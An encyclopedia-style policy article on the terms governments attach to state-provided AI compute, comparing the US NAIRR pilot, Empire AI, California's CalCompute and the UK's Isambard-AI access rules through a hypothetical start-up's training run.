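# Conditions attached to state-provided compute for AI developers

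## How governments provide computing power and attach terms to it

Compute is the processing power, supplied by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. State-provided compute is compute that a government gives away, lends or subsidises. Governments were already buying supercomputers for physicists and weather forecasters in the twentieth century. In the 2020s they began to offer computing time specifically for AI, to companies as well as universities. In return, they often ask for published results, secure handling of the model, or sometimes a chance to test it before release. These conditions are contractual, so they bind only the developers who accept the offer.

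### Why developers ask the state

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. To train it, software runs data through the model, measures the error in the output, adjusts the weights slightly and starts again, across a huge body of text or images. Every pass costs arithmetic, and the total rises with both the number of weights and the amount of data. Engineers count that total in operations. Funders usually count in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip (a graphics processing unit, or GPU) in use for one hour. The research group Epoch AI uses a formula that converts one into the other:

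GPU-hours = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × share of that peak achieved × 3,600)

An Nvidia H100, the chip that serves as the industry's yardstick, peaks at about 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. A training run that needs 10^24 operations and achieves 40% of that peak takes about 700,000 GPU-hours, which cost $1.4 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI listed as known in July 2026, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, 500 times as many as this example. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs have grown three and a half times a year. Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. Analysts measure the size of their data centres in H100-equivalents, the number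 of H100 chips with the same performance, and the largest known site has 1.5 million.

Universities have far less computing power than this. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. On four GPUs, the 700,000-GPU-hour run above would take twenty years. Small firms and nonprofits have a similar problem. In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open language-model projects, an interviewee from the research group EleutherAI says that most organisations do not have the machines to train a language model of this kind.

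*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) reported that most researchers and start-ups mainly need a small cluster of GPUs for development work. The paper, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts. Such a cluster is far smaller than what a frontier developer uses, so a public program can help many applicants even though, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), such efforts are unlikely to close the gap with the leading companies.

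### Five forms of provision

The oldest form of state-provided compute is free time on a public machine. A public body buys the computer, and a host (a university, a research centre or sometimes a company) runs it. Researchers apply, reviewers score the projects, and each successful project gets an allocation, which is a fixed amount of computing time for a set period. The user then signs the host's access terms, a contract that includes the rules on acceptable use. The owner and the host are often different bodies. For example, EuroHPC JU, the European Union's joint supercomputing undertaking, will own the machine at the new Dutch AI Factory, and a Dutch consortium will manage it (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

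With vouchers or credits, the government pays some or all of a developer's bill at a commercial cloud provider. *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024) found that some Chinese cities cover 40–50% of the cost this way. Because the provider owns the machines and the developer is its ordinary customer, the government has to set its terms in a separate agreement and rely on others to learn what the developer ran.

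A compute prize is a contest whose winners receive computing time, with or without cash. The organiser may own or rent the machine, and the contest rules become the contract. In South Korea's AI model competition, the organiser grants computing power in instalments, called tranches, and releases each one only after the team has met its earlier duties.

The state can also act as a guaranteed customer. A company or consortium builds and owns the site, and the government commits in advance to buy some of the computing time, which it can pass on to users it chooses. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking opened a tender on this model in July 2026 (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). The Council of the EU (2025) had specified that the Union's guaranteed purchase should be worth up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure, so private money has to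 cover most of the rest.

Finally, a government may supply only the land or power that a data centre needs. A company owns the chips, and the government's only contract is its lease with that company. Developers who later rent capacity at the site deal with the company, so the government's terms apply to a developer only if it is the tenant or if the tenant has to pass the terms on. The AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* urges the US Congress to attach strong conditions, including public ownership, to all such projects.

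| Form | Who owns the machine | Who signs the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Free time on a public machine | A public body | The user and the host |
| Vouchers or credits | A commercial cloud provider | The user and the funding agency; separately, the user and the provider |
| Compute prize | The organiser or its supplier | The winner and the organiser |
| Guaranteed purchase | A company or consortium | The state and the operator; then each user who receives the time |
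| Lease of land or power | The company that leases the site | The company and the government as landlord |

### What the terms bind, and when

Some terms determine who may apply, by nationality, size, legal status or the merit of the project. Use conditions limit what the recipient may run on the machine. A security condition requires the recipient to protect systems, data or model weights, or to screen the people who may use them. An openness condition requires the recipient to publish what the allocation produced, which can mean papers, data, code or model weights. (A model has "open weights" once its developer has made them available for others to download and run.) A testing condition requires the recipient to let a government body test the model, usually before release.

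In most countries that Davies and Vipra looked at, officials were still exploring conditions on use, and the usual requirements were open publication and particular licences. Davies and Vipra's recommendations include safety testing, which they say programs "could" add with help from regulators.

When a condition applies matters as much as what it requires. In *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities*, a paper on public support for private firms, the economists Mazzucato and Rodrik (2023) separate what a firm must do to qualify from what it must do during or after the support. For compute, it helps to split the later period at the point when the computing time runs out. Mazzucato and Rodrik do not count a rule that only small firms may apply as a condition, because it is not meant to change anyone's behaviour. But an eligibility rule has worked like a condition if firms adopt a cleaner technology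 in order to qualify.

Tern, a hypothetical start-up with twelve staff, wants to train a model that drafts hospital discharge letters. It needs the 700,000 GPU-hours calculated earlier and applies for them on a public machine.

Before it gets access, Tern has to show that it is a domestic company with fewer than 250 employees. It already is, so it does not have to change anything. The call also requires a hospital partner, so Tern, which had planned to work alone, finds one. The host then checks the identity of every engineer who will log in, as a security condition.

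While using the compute, Tern may run only the project it described. It may not resell its hours or lend its accounts, and it must keep patient records encrypted and report any breach within a day. The funder releases the allocation in two parts, the second when Tern demonstrates a smaller working model. The host can see how many hours each account uses and can close an account the same day, which gives Tern good reason to comply.

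Three conditions apply once Tern has used its computing time and has a finished model. Under the testing condition, a government institute gets the model for four weeks before release. Under the openness condition, Tern publishes the weights and a technical paper within six months. Under the security condition, Tern must guard the weights until the institute has finished, and a funder that wants open weights has to accept that this duty ends on the day of publication. If Tern stalls, the host has no computing time left to withhold. The funder can turn down Tern's next application, or use a clawback (a right to recover money or benefits already given) if the contract includes one.

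### What the firm would have done anyway

Whether Tern signs depends on its outside option, the best alternative it has if it refuses the public offer. If an investor would pay the $1.4 million to rent the same hours commercially, Tern will reject any terms that would cost it more than that in lost sales and delay. If it has no investor, its alternative is to drop the project, so it will accept much more burdensome terms.

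Additionality is the extent to which a condition secures something that neither the law nor the developer's own plans would have secured. The openness condition gains the public nothing if Tern already planned to publish its weights, but if Tern had planned to keep them private and sell access, the condition produces a public model that would not otherwise exist. A clause requiring Tern to obey data-protection law creates no new duty, though it may give the host a faster remedy than a court would.

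The developers most willing to accept openness conditions tend to be those whose behavior the conditions would change least. A university group with four GPUs will accept nearly any terms, but it would probably have published its work anyway. A company that wants to keep its model weights private tends to have a plan for selling them, and it often also has investors and another way to get compute.

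### Where the idea came from

Officials attached terms to computing time well before there was a theory of the practice. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the usual reference for that theory, argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large training runs are hard to hide, owners can deny others access to physical chips, computing power is easy to measure, and a handful of companies dominate key steps of production. Governments could use these properties to see who is building what, enforce rules, and steer AI by deciding which people and projects get compute. The paper calls this steering "allocation", a broader use of the word than granting hours to one project, and gives the US research resource as a standard example. A government could, for instance, speed up the development of defensive tools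 so that they are ready before the threats they counter. The paper also suggests a possible requirement to open-source defensive technologies built with subsidised compute.

Sastry and colleagues called allocation "a blunt tool" because the government has to know in advance which users will do good and which will do harm. They also warned that subsidised compute still needs oversight, since poorly supervised science funding has paid for unjustifiably risky research in other fields. Conditions partly address the need for advance knowledge, because the funder does not have to guess how a recipient will behave if it can specify the behaviour in the contract and check for compliance.

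Mazzucato and Rodrik had already supplied a way to describe such contracts, though with factories and vaccines in mind. Their taxonomy has four dimensions:

- the behaviour that the government targets: fair access to the product, a socially useful direction, a share of profits, or reinvestment
- whether the terms are fixed for everyone or open to negotiation
- how the two sides share losses and gains
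- whether there are measurable criteria and someone to monitor them

Most compute programs fall into the same part of this taxonomy. An openness condition is a demand for access, and standard access terms are fixed. When machine time is free, the state bears the whole computing cost of a failed project, whereas a 50% voucher leaves the firm with half. Profit-sharing is rare, which Davies and Vipra attribute to the programs' focus on basic research. The taxonomy is descriptive, and the economists did not try to measure the effects of the conditions in their sample cases. Venugopalan, who reviewed the peer-reviewed 2026 version for Harvard's Kennedy School, concluded that conditions work when they are clear and a capable government monitors and enforces them. That is plausible, but it rests on a few illustrative cases.

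Later writing has mostly shown that governments seldom use this tool. Bateyko and Levy (2025) searched more than 40,000 US federal grant notices from 2009 to 2024 and found 407 that funded AI or encouraged its use. Only nine grant programs had review criteria or conditions specific to AI. Their paper, *One Bad NOFO?*, also describes how the US housing department paid for security cameras to curb crime in public housing, and some housing officials used them with facial recognition to track tenants. This broke no grant rules. The department could only ban automated surveillance in future grants, because agencies can rarely add terms after funding begins.

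*After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) found a similar imbalance in ten programs that give academics access to AI models or compute. Nine specified who could apply, but six did not state how long access would last, and seven reported no measure of use or results. Only one of the ten, the US research resource, was a public agency's program, so the findings reflect AI companies' practices more than governments'.

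The form in which a government provides compute may act as an unwritten condition on which models researchers use. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) analysed 104,226 scientific papers that cite AI models. Papers that acknowledged cloud or model credits from a vendor were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use an open-weight model than otherwise comparable papers, while those that acknowledged donated hardware or supercomputer allocations were 1.1 points more likely to. Trišović and Sivaloganathan suggest that this is because researchers can use credits only for what one vendor offers, but can load any model onto a supercomputer. These are correlations, and among papers with complete country data the difference for credits shrinks to 1.1 points and is no longer statistically significant. The credits also came from companies' own schemes, so a government voucher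 that several competing clouds accept might not have the same effect.

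## The United States research resource: open results, on machines partly lent by companies

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US federal program that gives researchers free compute for AI. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, leads it. NAIRR has no supercomputer of its own, so it matches successful applicants to machines that universities and national laboratories run, or to computing credits and model access that companies donate.

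### From task force to operations center

In 2020 Congress told NSF to form a task force to work out whether such a resource was feasible and how to build it. Its twelve members came in equal numbers from government, universities and private organisations. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for computers, data and other resources, and a separate organisation would need $55–65 million a year to run the system.

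Congress did not provide that money. In October 2023 President Biden ordered NSF to start a pilot within 90 days, and it opened in January 2024 with contributions from 11 federal agencies and 25 private partners, according to FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support*. The Trump administration kept the pilot and recommended a permanent operations center to run it. In September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it had won the five-year, $35 million contract for the center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reported that the pilot had by then served about 900 research teams and educators.

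The award is $7 million a year, roughly an eighth of what the task force wanted for running costs alone. NSF's call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), bars spending the money on research hardware, so the computing power has to come from companies or from machines that federal agencies already fund. The center has some say over conditions. It must set security requirements for users, partners and machines, and within a year it must give NSF a plan for taking over allocations, so the access terms could change from 2027.

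As of early September 2026, Congress had not passed a law making the program permanent. The CREATE AI Act, which would do so, has a House version and a Senate version. The House Science Committee approved the House version by 29 votes to 0 in June 2026, and LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action since. Four senators introduced the Senate version in April. If neither version passes before this Congress ends in January 2027, both will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

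The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) would restrict access more than the pilot does but require less openness from users. It would exclude anyone who works for the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and NSF would "encourage" users to make their software open source. NSF could also charge some users for access, as long as it kept a free tier. A start-up that pays the full cost of its computing time has little reason to accept an openness condition as well. In a press release from the Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026), the sponsors promised a focus on safety and reliability, but the bill does not require anyone to test models.

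A broader draft framework by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan might bring compute and testing closer together. It would write into law both NAIRR and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal AI standards and security office, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It also has safety provisions for frontier models and would override many state AI laws. The article does not mention any requirement that NAIRR users submit their models to CAISI.

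### What an applicant agrees to

An applicant writes a proposal of up to three pages. Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, set out the rules as they stood in January 2026:

- The project must have an AI component.
- Everyone on it must work through an eligible organisation physically based in the United States, though most machines are open to non-citizens.
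- The team must use its allocation within 12 months.
- The team must make its research products openly available.

Universities, nonprofits and public agencies are eligible, and so are start-ups and small businesses with federal grants, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Tern, the hypothetical start-up with the hospital-letter model, could apply if it held one.

At least two reviewers judge each proposal on its fit with the program's focus areas, its readiness, its feasibility, its need for the resources, the team's experience and the estimate of computing time. None of these criteria concerns the harm a finished model might do.

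The openness condition dates from 2024, when the NAIRR Pilot required in its first call for proposals that "all project results must be open and publishable." Researchers who expected to produce something they could commercialise had to make their own arrangements with a machine's operator. In a later version, which Columbia University reproduces for its staff in *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, the pilot asks teams to make all project products public "to the extent possible". Under that wording, a team that trained a model on hospital records could presumably publish the paper and the code but keep the weights private.

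Since most users are academics, the condition probably affects code, data and weights more than papers, if researchers comply. They have not always complied with similar rules in publicly funded science. NSF checks compliance mainly through a public list of projects and the reports each team must send. Teams send short updates after one and six months and a three-page report at the end.

Each machine's operator adds its own policy. Several of the machines also belong to ACCESS, NSF's general program for sharing research supercomputers, and ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) is a good example of such terms. It reserves computing time for teaching and for "open research intended for publication" and bans use for financial gain, which would probably rule out Tern if it meant to sell its model. Users may do only the work they described in their application. They must protect their passwords,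 obey export-control law and report any security breach immediately, and project leaders must vet the people they add. ACCESS or the operator can suspend or close an account.

None of these rules requires safety testing or requires users to secure model weights. The security conditions protect accounts, sensitive data and the machines. A user could copy a newly trained model to an unprotected laptop without breaking the ACCESS policy.

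NAIRR has treated safety mainly as a research topic. The first call gave priority to "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", including work on testing models and defending them against attacks. From May 2024 safety research was one of many focus areas (Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, *NAIRR Program*). In September 2025, *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) gave applicants a list that refers to "interpretability, security and trust" and no longer uses the word "safety". NSF has thus steered some compute towards safety research, which is "allocation" in Sastry and colleagues' broad sense, but it has not asked people who train models on the machines to take any particular precautions.

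The 2023 task force had wanted more screening. It recommended regular training for users and an ethics advisory board to help develop criteria for judging proposals by their effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. It also proposed a separate secure zone for legally protected data and a set of safeguards called the Five Safes: safe projects, people, settings, data and outputs. British statisticians devised the framework for research on confidential records, and "safe outputs" refers to checking that published results do not reveal anything about individuals, not to testing models. The ethics criteria would not have been a testing condition either, because they would have applied to projects before they began.

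Little of that screening is visible in the pilot's review process. At the launch an NSF official said that an external ethics committee would advise on standards for datasets, but the 2026 review criteria do not include an ethics test. NSF could get help with testing from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI and is already a NAIRR partner. NSF lists the institute's contribution as expertise in risk management, testing and evaluation. For now that expertise is for helping to manage the pilot, and users do not have to submit anything to the institute.

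### How much computing power there is

In January 2026 the federally supported machines had 1,360 H100-class chips. The largest groups were 608 at the Texas Advanced Computing Center and 456 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The machines also had about 900 A100s, the previous generation of Nvidia chip, and some older or more specialised hardware. NAIRR users share some of these machines with users who are allocated time through ACCESS.

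NAIRR is too small for a frontier developer to train its next model on, whatever conditions are attached. Tern's training run of 700,000 GPU-hours would occupy all 1,360 chips for three weeks. At the same efficiency, a run the size of Grok 4's would take about 29 years. The largest known commercial site has about 1,100 times as much capacity.

### When AI developers are the suppliers

Companies have provided a large share of what the pilot offers. When the pilot had made just over 340 awards, UIDP, an association of universities and companies, put NSF's investment at $30 million and industry's in-kind contributions at $80 million a year. The industry figure may overstate the cost to the companies if they valued their credits at the prices customers pay. The table shows some of the pledges that NSF lists and their status in January 2026.

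| Supplier | Pledge | Intended use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $24 million of cloud computing | General | On pause |
| Microsoft | $20 million of cloud credits | General | Available |
| Amazon Web Services | Credits for at least 20 projects | General | On pause |
| Voltage Park | One million GPU-hours | General | Available |
| OpenAI | Up to $1.25 million in credits and accounts | Mostly research on safety, evaluations and societal impacts | Available |
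| Anthropic | Access to its Claude model for 10 researchers | Climate research | Available |

OpenAI and Anthropic lend access to finished models. A researcher can send questions to Claude and study the answers, but cannot inspect the weights or publish them. The openness condition therefore covers the researcher's paper, data and code, but not the model.

Donors can decide what their gifts are for, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. On its larger clusters, Microsoft gives preference to projects that can start immediately and keep the chips fully busy. This is a sensible way to avoid waste, but it favours experienced teams over the newcomers that NAIRR was partly meant to help. Companies have even more control in the newer Deep Partnerships track, where the research areas, each side's expectations and the deadlines vary by partner.

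Suppliers also take part in allocation. Once reviewers have selected the proposals, a matching committee assigns each one to a machine or service and may change how much it receives. According to Dahan and colleagues, every resource provider has a representative on the committee. Applicants can ask to stay hidden from the companies only if all the resources they request are government-funded.

This arrangement is practical because a supplier knows best whether its system suits a project, but it is awkward for research on the suppliers themselves. A team that applied for OpenAI credits to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's models would be showing the company its plan before starting work. Dahan and colleagues do not explain whether a supplier may refuse a project. If it may, a company could veto outside research on its own products, at least where the research relied on its credits.

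Suppliers can also stop offering computing. Michael and Middelkoop listed the Nvidia, Amazon and Google cloud services as "on pause" in September 2025, and all three were still on pause in January 2026. Nvidia's pledge of $24 million in computing was the largest that any company had stated in dollars. The guides give no reasons for the pauses, but projects may simply have used up what the companies promised, a possibility mentioned in the earlier Argonne call. Even so, a public program that relies on voluntary gifts cannot guarantee a researcher the same resource from one year to the next.

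OpenAI and Anthropic train some of the most capable models in the world, but they take part in NAIRR as donors, which leaves NSF with little leverage to impose conditions on them. NSF cannot demand a safety test in return for computing time that neither company has asked for. If it made such a test a condition of taking part, either company could withdraw and lose little, though the researchers who use its models would lose something too. The federal government has more leverage where companies want something from it, such as a lease of public land for a data centre.

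### New York and California

Empire AI is a state-backed consortium of universities and research institutions in New York with its own shared machines. Its terms, published in July 2025, resemble NAIRR's in many respects. Project leaders must live in the United States and be faculty or staff of a member institution, users may do only approved work, and nobody may log in from countries on a restricted list. The terms include nothing about safety testing or the security of model weights.

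Empire AI and NAIRR differ on openness. Empire AI's users should credit it in any papers and presentations, but they need not publish their results, code or weights. Data on the system belong to the project leader and the project, subject to the rules of the university and its funders, and Empire AI makes no claim to them. A research group could train a model there and keep it private, which NAIRR's rules would at least discourage.

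Empire AI is firmer about reporting. A project report and a one-slide summary are due a month after the allocation ends, and a team that does not send them cannot get another. This gives the consortium some leverage over users who have used their computing time and want more. It could enforce an openness condition the same way if it had one.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, combines a plan for public compute with duties on frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law sets up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would be at the University of California if possible. The consortium's report is due by January 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only once the legislature funds it. Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations must publish information about each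 new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

A developer owes the law's safety duties whether or not it uses CalCompute, and accepting computing time there does not impose them. Linking the two would have had little effect, because few users of a university cluster will come near the threshold of 10^26 operations, and a company that crosses it must already obey the law. A run of that size is a hundred times the size of Tern's and would cost about $140 million at the same rental price. NAIRR's 1,360 H100-class chips would need almost six years to complete it. Conditions for smaller developers would have to come from CalCompute's own access terms. Those do not exist yet, but the consortium's task includes recommending how the cluster should choose its users and projects.

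## The United Kingdom's research supercomputers: what the access terms require

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the United Kingdom's group of publicly funded supercomputers for AI. Its main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation, four times as many as NAIRR's federally supported machines had in January 2026. Universities, public bodies and companies can use it for free, but its standard contract bans commercial use.

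The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* reports that Isambard-AI cost £225 million and supported about 1,000 projects in its first year. Every call for access attracted more demand than the machine could meet. A second machine, Zenith in Cambridge, replaced the older Dawn in 2026. The government plans to expand the whole resource twentyfold by 2030.

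Three bodies allocate time on Isambard-AI. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, runs most of the calls with the government's science ministry. This ministry was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until 2026, when a new government disbanded it and moved its work to a larger business and science department, according to Computer Weekly. The Sovereign AI Unit, a £500 million government fund for AI companies, allocates time to start-ups. The University of Bristol has 5% for its own staff, according to *The Isambard supercomputers* (Williams, 2025).

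The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Applying for Access* explains that the centre, the university unit that runs the machine, cannot grant or extend allocations from outside bodies. The centre can monitor users and block their access, but those bodies decide whether users get more hours.

### Access routes and the size of allocations

| Route | Who can apply | Compute per project | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
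| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours | 3 months |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | 20,000 GPU-hours | 3 months |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Universities, companies and others | 50,000–150,000 GPU-hours | 6 months |
| AI for Science | Researchers in priority fields | 200,000–1 million GPU-hours | 6 months |
| AI Open Access (closed July 2026) | Universities, companies and others | 50,000–1.4 million GPU-hours | 6 or 12 months |
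| Sovereign AI (round closed) | UK start-ups | Up to 1 million GPU-hours | Not stated |
| Cloud pilot (closed July 2026) | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to £400,000 of cloud credits | Not stated |

All projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it, according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. For Rapid Access, officials do a light review every week and aim to give companies whose applications succeed access within two weeks. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* lists three questions for that review: whether the project is in scope, whether the computing time would add value, and whether the compliance information raises any concerns.

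The largest allocations came from the *AI open access call* (2026), which had a budget of 8 million GPU-hours, about a sixth of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. Its upper limit of 1.4 million GPU-hours per allocation was twice what Tern, the hypothetical start-up, needs. Applicants reviewed one another's proposals, and a partial lottery decided among those that scored well. One of the four criteria, which NAIRR does not have, was how the team would handle ethics and responsible research. A reviewer could have used it to mark down a project likely to produce a dangerous model, but the reviewer would have been another applicant, who might have known nothing about the risk.

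The Sovereign AI Unit's first call, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), was open for one week, and only universities and public research organisations could apply. By 2026 the unit was offering supercomputer time to start-ups, and the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* named six that would receive it, including Cosine, which makes a coding assistant, and Twig, which uses automated laboratories to design microbes.

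Within three months, more than 200 applicants had asked the unit for over 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI could not supply that much in a year even if it did no other work. The unit doubled the computing time available to start-ups. The conditions in Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* are modest. Companies undergo due diligence, and the unit expects them to obey the law, including copyright law. With so many applicants, the unit could probably have imposed stricter terms and still used every hour.

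The cloud pilot offered credits with commercial providers to about 20 companies. Its security condition has the most severe sanctions of any AIRR route. Under the *Cloud access call* (2026), users who ignore the system's operating procedures face civil and criminal liability "up to and including imprisonment". The ministry also expects applicants to take part in surveys and interviews about the pilot, but they can withdraw from these at any time.

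### What an Isambard user agrees to

Each new user accepts the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Access Terms* on behalf of an employer or institution, which then has a contract with the University of Bristol. Cambridge has its own agreement for its machine. The April 2026 version of the Bristol terms had four schedules, but by August the website menu on the centre's *End User License Terms* page listed only two, so the centre may have revised the terms.

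Users may run only the project they described in their application. It must have a UKRI grant unless the university agrees otherwise in writing.

The openness condition is stricter than NAIRR's, at least as written. Users agree to "disseminate the useful results" of all their research, and another clause requires them to make all results freely available. Neither clause sets a deadline or mentions model weights, so a team might argue that publishing a paper and some code is enough. Whoever creates intellectual property on the machine normally owns it, according to the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Schedule 1*, which reproduces parts of UKRI's grant agreement with the university. *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* (Saran, 2026) reports that the government also announced funding for open-source developers' compute in June 2026. Such developers mostly publish their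 models anyway.

Users must comply "where relevant" with the EU AI Act and any UK laws on AI. This mostly restates duties that developers already have. Many academic projects may have nothing to comply with, because the EU Act exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. A separate clause requires users to run AI in line with government guidance, which is normally optional, as well as law. The government could in principle use this clause to introduce safety practices without rewriting the terms, at least for work on the machine itself.

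The security conditions are mostly about foreign access to technology. Users are fully responsible for complying with UK and US export controls and with the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers block purchases of companies and assets on security grounds. They must also follow UKRI's Trusted Research principles, which cover checks on collaborators. These duties apply to a project's output as well as to the people with access to the machine. The terms also require users to secure their accounts and "Material" appropriately, but set no standard of protection. Material includes computational results, so it should cover model weights on the machine.

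Before a project starts, the university or UKRI may ask the applicant due-diligence questions. The terms treat the answers as warranties (contractual promises that they are true), so a wrong answer breaks the contract even if the mistake was honest. Users may send and receive data only at the locations they gave in those answers.

Users must give the university information about their Material that it reasonably requests to check compliance. They must also help when UKRI, the government or a court requires information from the university. The centre also keeps its own records. In 2024, Williams and Alam's *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity* described a plan to send logs from all the centre's systems to an off-site security centre. Those logs were mainly for detecting intruders and would not necessarily show what a model could do.

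If the university or UKRI thinks a user is breaking the terms, the university can suspend access. It can close the account for a material breach or if the user's work poses a security risk to the machine or a third party. It can also sue for losses, including damage to its reputation, and users must cover its costs if their work leads someone else to sue. In most cases, the university limits its own liability to £1,000.

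In April 2026 the government minister Baroness Lloyd (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave Parliament a similar list of sanctions: investigation, suspension or termination, withdrawal of the allocation and contractual remedies. The question also covered monitoring and audits to prevent copyright infringement. Lloyd referred to "operational conditions" in her answer but did not describe any.

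### Commercial use and subsidy law

The ban on commercial use is hard to reconcile with the access routes for companies. Rapid Access is for developing AI products before they go on sale, and UKRI wants companies to use it to respond to market opportunities. Users also promise that their research is not for "private or commercial consumption or gain", but a start-up with investors is almost certainly seeking gain.

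A broad definition of research removes part of the conflict. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Schedule 4* uses the definition in the Frascati Manual, the international standard for statistics on research and development, which includes using existing knowledge to create or improve products and processes ("experimental development"). A company that builds and tests a prototype is therefore doing research, but one that serves paying customers from the machine is using it commercially. The University of Bristol also treats company-funded research by its own doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers as non-commercial, and it refers commercial projects to a committee.

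Users who get access through UKRI also accept a second set of terms, the award conditions in their offer letter, by logging in and using the compute. These conditions may permit some of what the university's standard terms forbid. UKRI's public guidance does not include them, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company has to publish its results or which set of terms prevails if they conflict.

The ban is probably left over from an earlier plan for the machine. UKRI's 2023 grant to the university describes a resource for universities, nonprofits and public bodies. In April 2024, Williams and Alam still marked start-up access as "TBD". The government later invited companies to use the machine, apparently without removing the clause.

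The Subsidy Control Act 2022 also affects how UKRI treats companies. The Act limits the advantages that public bodies can give to businesses, and has replaced EU state-aid rules in most cases. Free computing time is an advantage of this kind even though no money changes hands. UKRI therefore caps the value of the compute as a share of a project's eligible costs, and the company has to fund the rest. UKRI (2025) set these limits for Rapid Access, and the 2026 open call had the same ones:

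| Type of work | Micro or small company | Medium-sized company |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study or industrial research | 70% | 60% |
| Experimental development | 45% | 35% |

Tern has twelve staff, so it is a small company, and its model would probably count as experimental development. If UKRI valued the 700,000 GPU-hours at $1.4 million, the whole project would have to cost at least $3.1 million, and Tern would have to cover the other $1.7 million in salaries, software and other eligible costs. If UKRI classed the project as industrial research, Tern's share would fall to $600,000. The rule favours companies that already have money, though much of their contribution may be salaries they would have paid anyway.

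Companies also have to declare earlier subsidies, and UKRI reassesses their subsidy position before it adds to a Rapid Access award. For the cloud pilot, the ministry planned to use a streamlined route, a ready-made scheme under which officials don't have to fully assess each award. Universities are exempt from the cost limits.

The same clause of the standard terms contains the duty to obey the Act and the duty to make results freely available. Open publication may therefore have been intended partly to stop an allocation from becoming a private benefit. The cost limits serve that purpose for companies, so UKRI might be more willing to let them keep their results private.

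### Three test cases

Suppose Tern trains its model on Isambard-AI under the standard terms and starts selling it to hospitals a year later. The ban on commercial use applies to use of the machine, and Tern is no longer using it. The university would have a better case under Tern's promise not to do research for commercial gain, especially if Tern had planned to sell the model from the start. But if UKRI had approved that plan under a route for product development, it would be hard to call the sale a breach. The university would have a stronger case if Tern had published nothing, because the standard terms require Tern to share useful results whether or not it sells the model.

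In the second case, a university trains a model on data about viruses and publishes the weights. Others then find that the model can help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. The terms contain no clause on dangerous capabilities. They ban using the machine for illegal or immoral purposes, including terrorism and violence, but the university's purpose was research. Export-control law might apply if the weights counted as controlled technology, and the clause on government guidance might apply if guidance on such models existed. Otherwise the contract, if anything, encourages publication. Because the terms do not define "useful results", the university could publish a paper and withhold the weights, but nothing clearly requires it to withhold them.

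If the Bristol centre learned of the danger during training, it could close the account because of the security risk to third parties. Once the weights were public, closing the account would not get them back. If a victim sued the centre's parent university, the university might recover its costs through the indemnity, but the indemnity would not compensate the victim.

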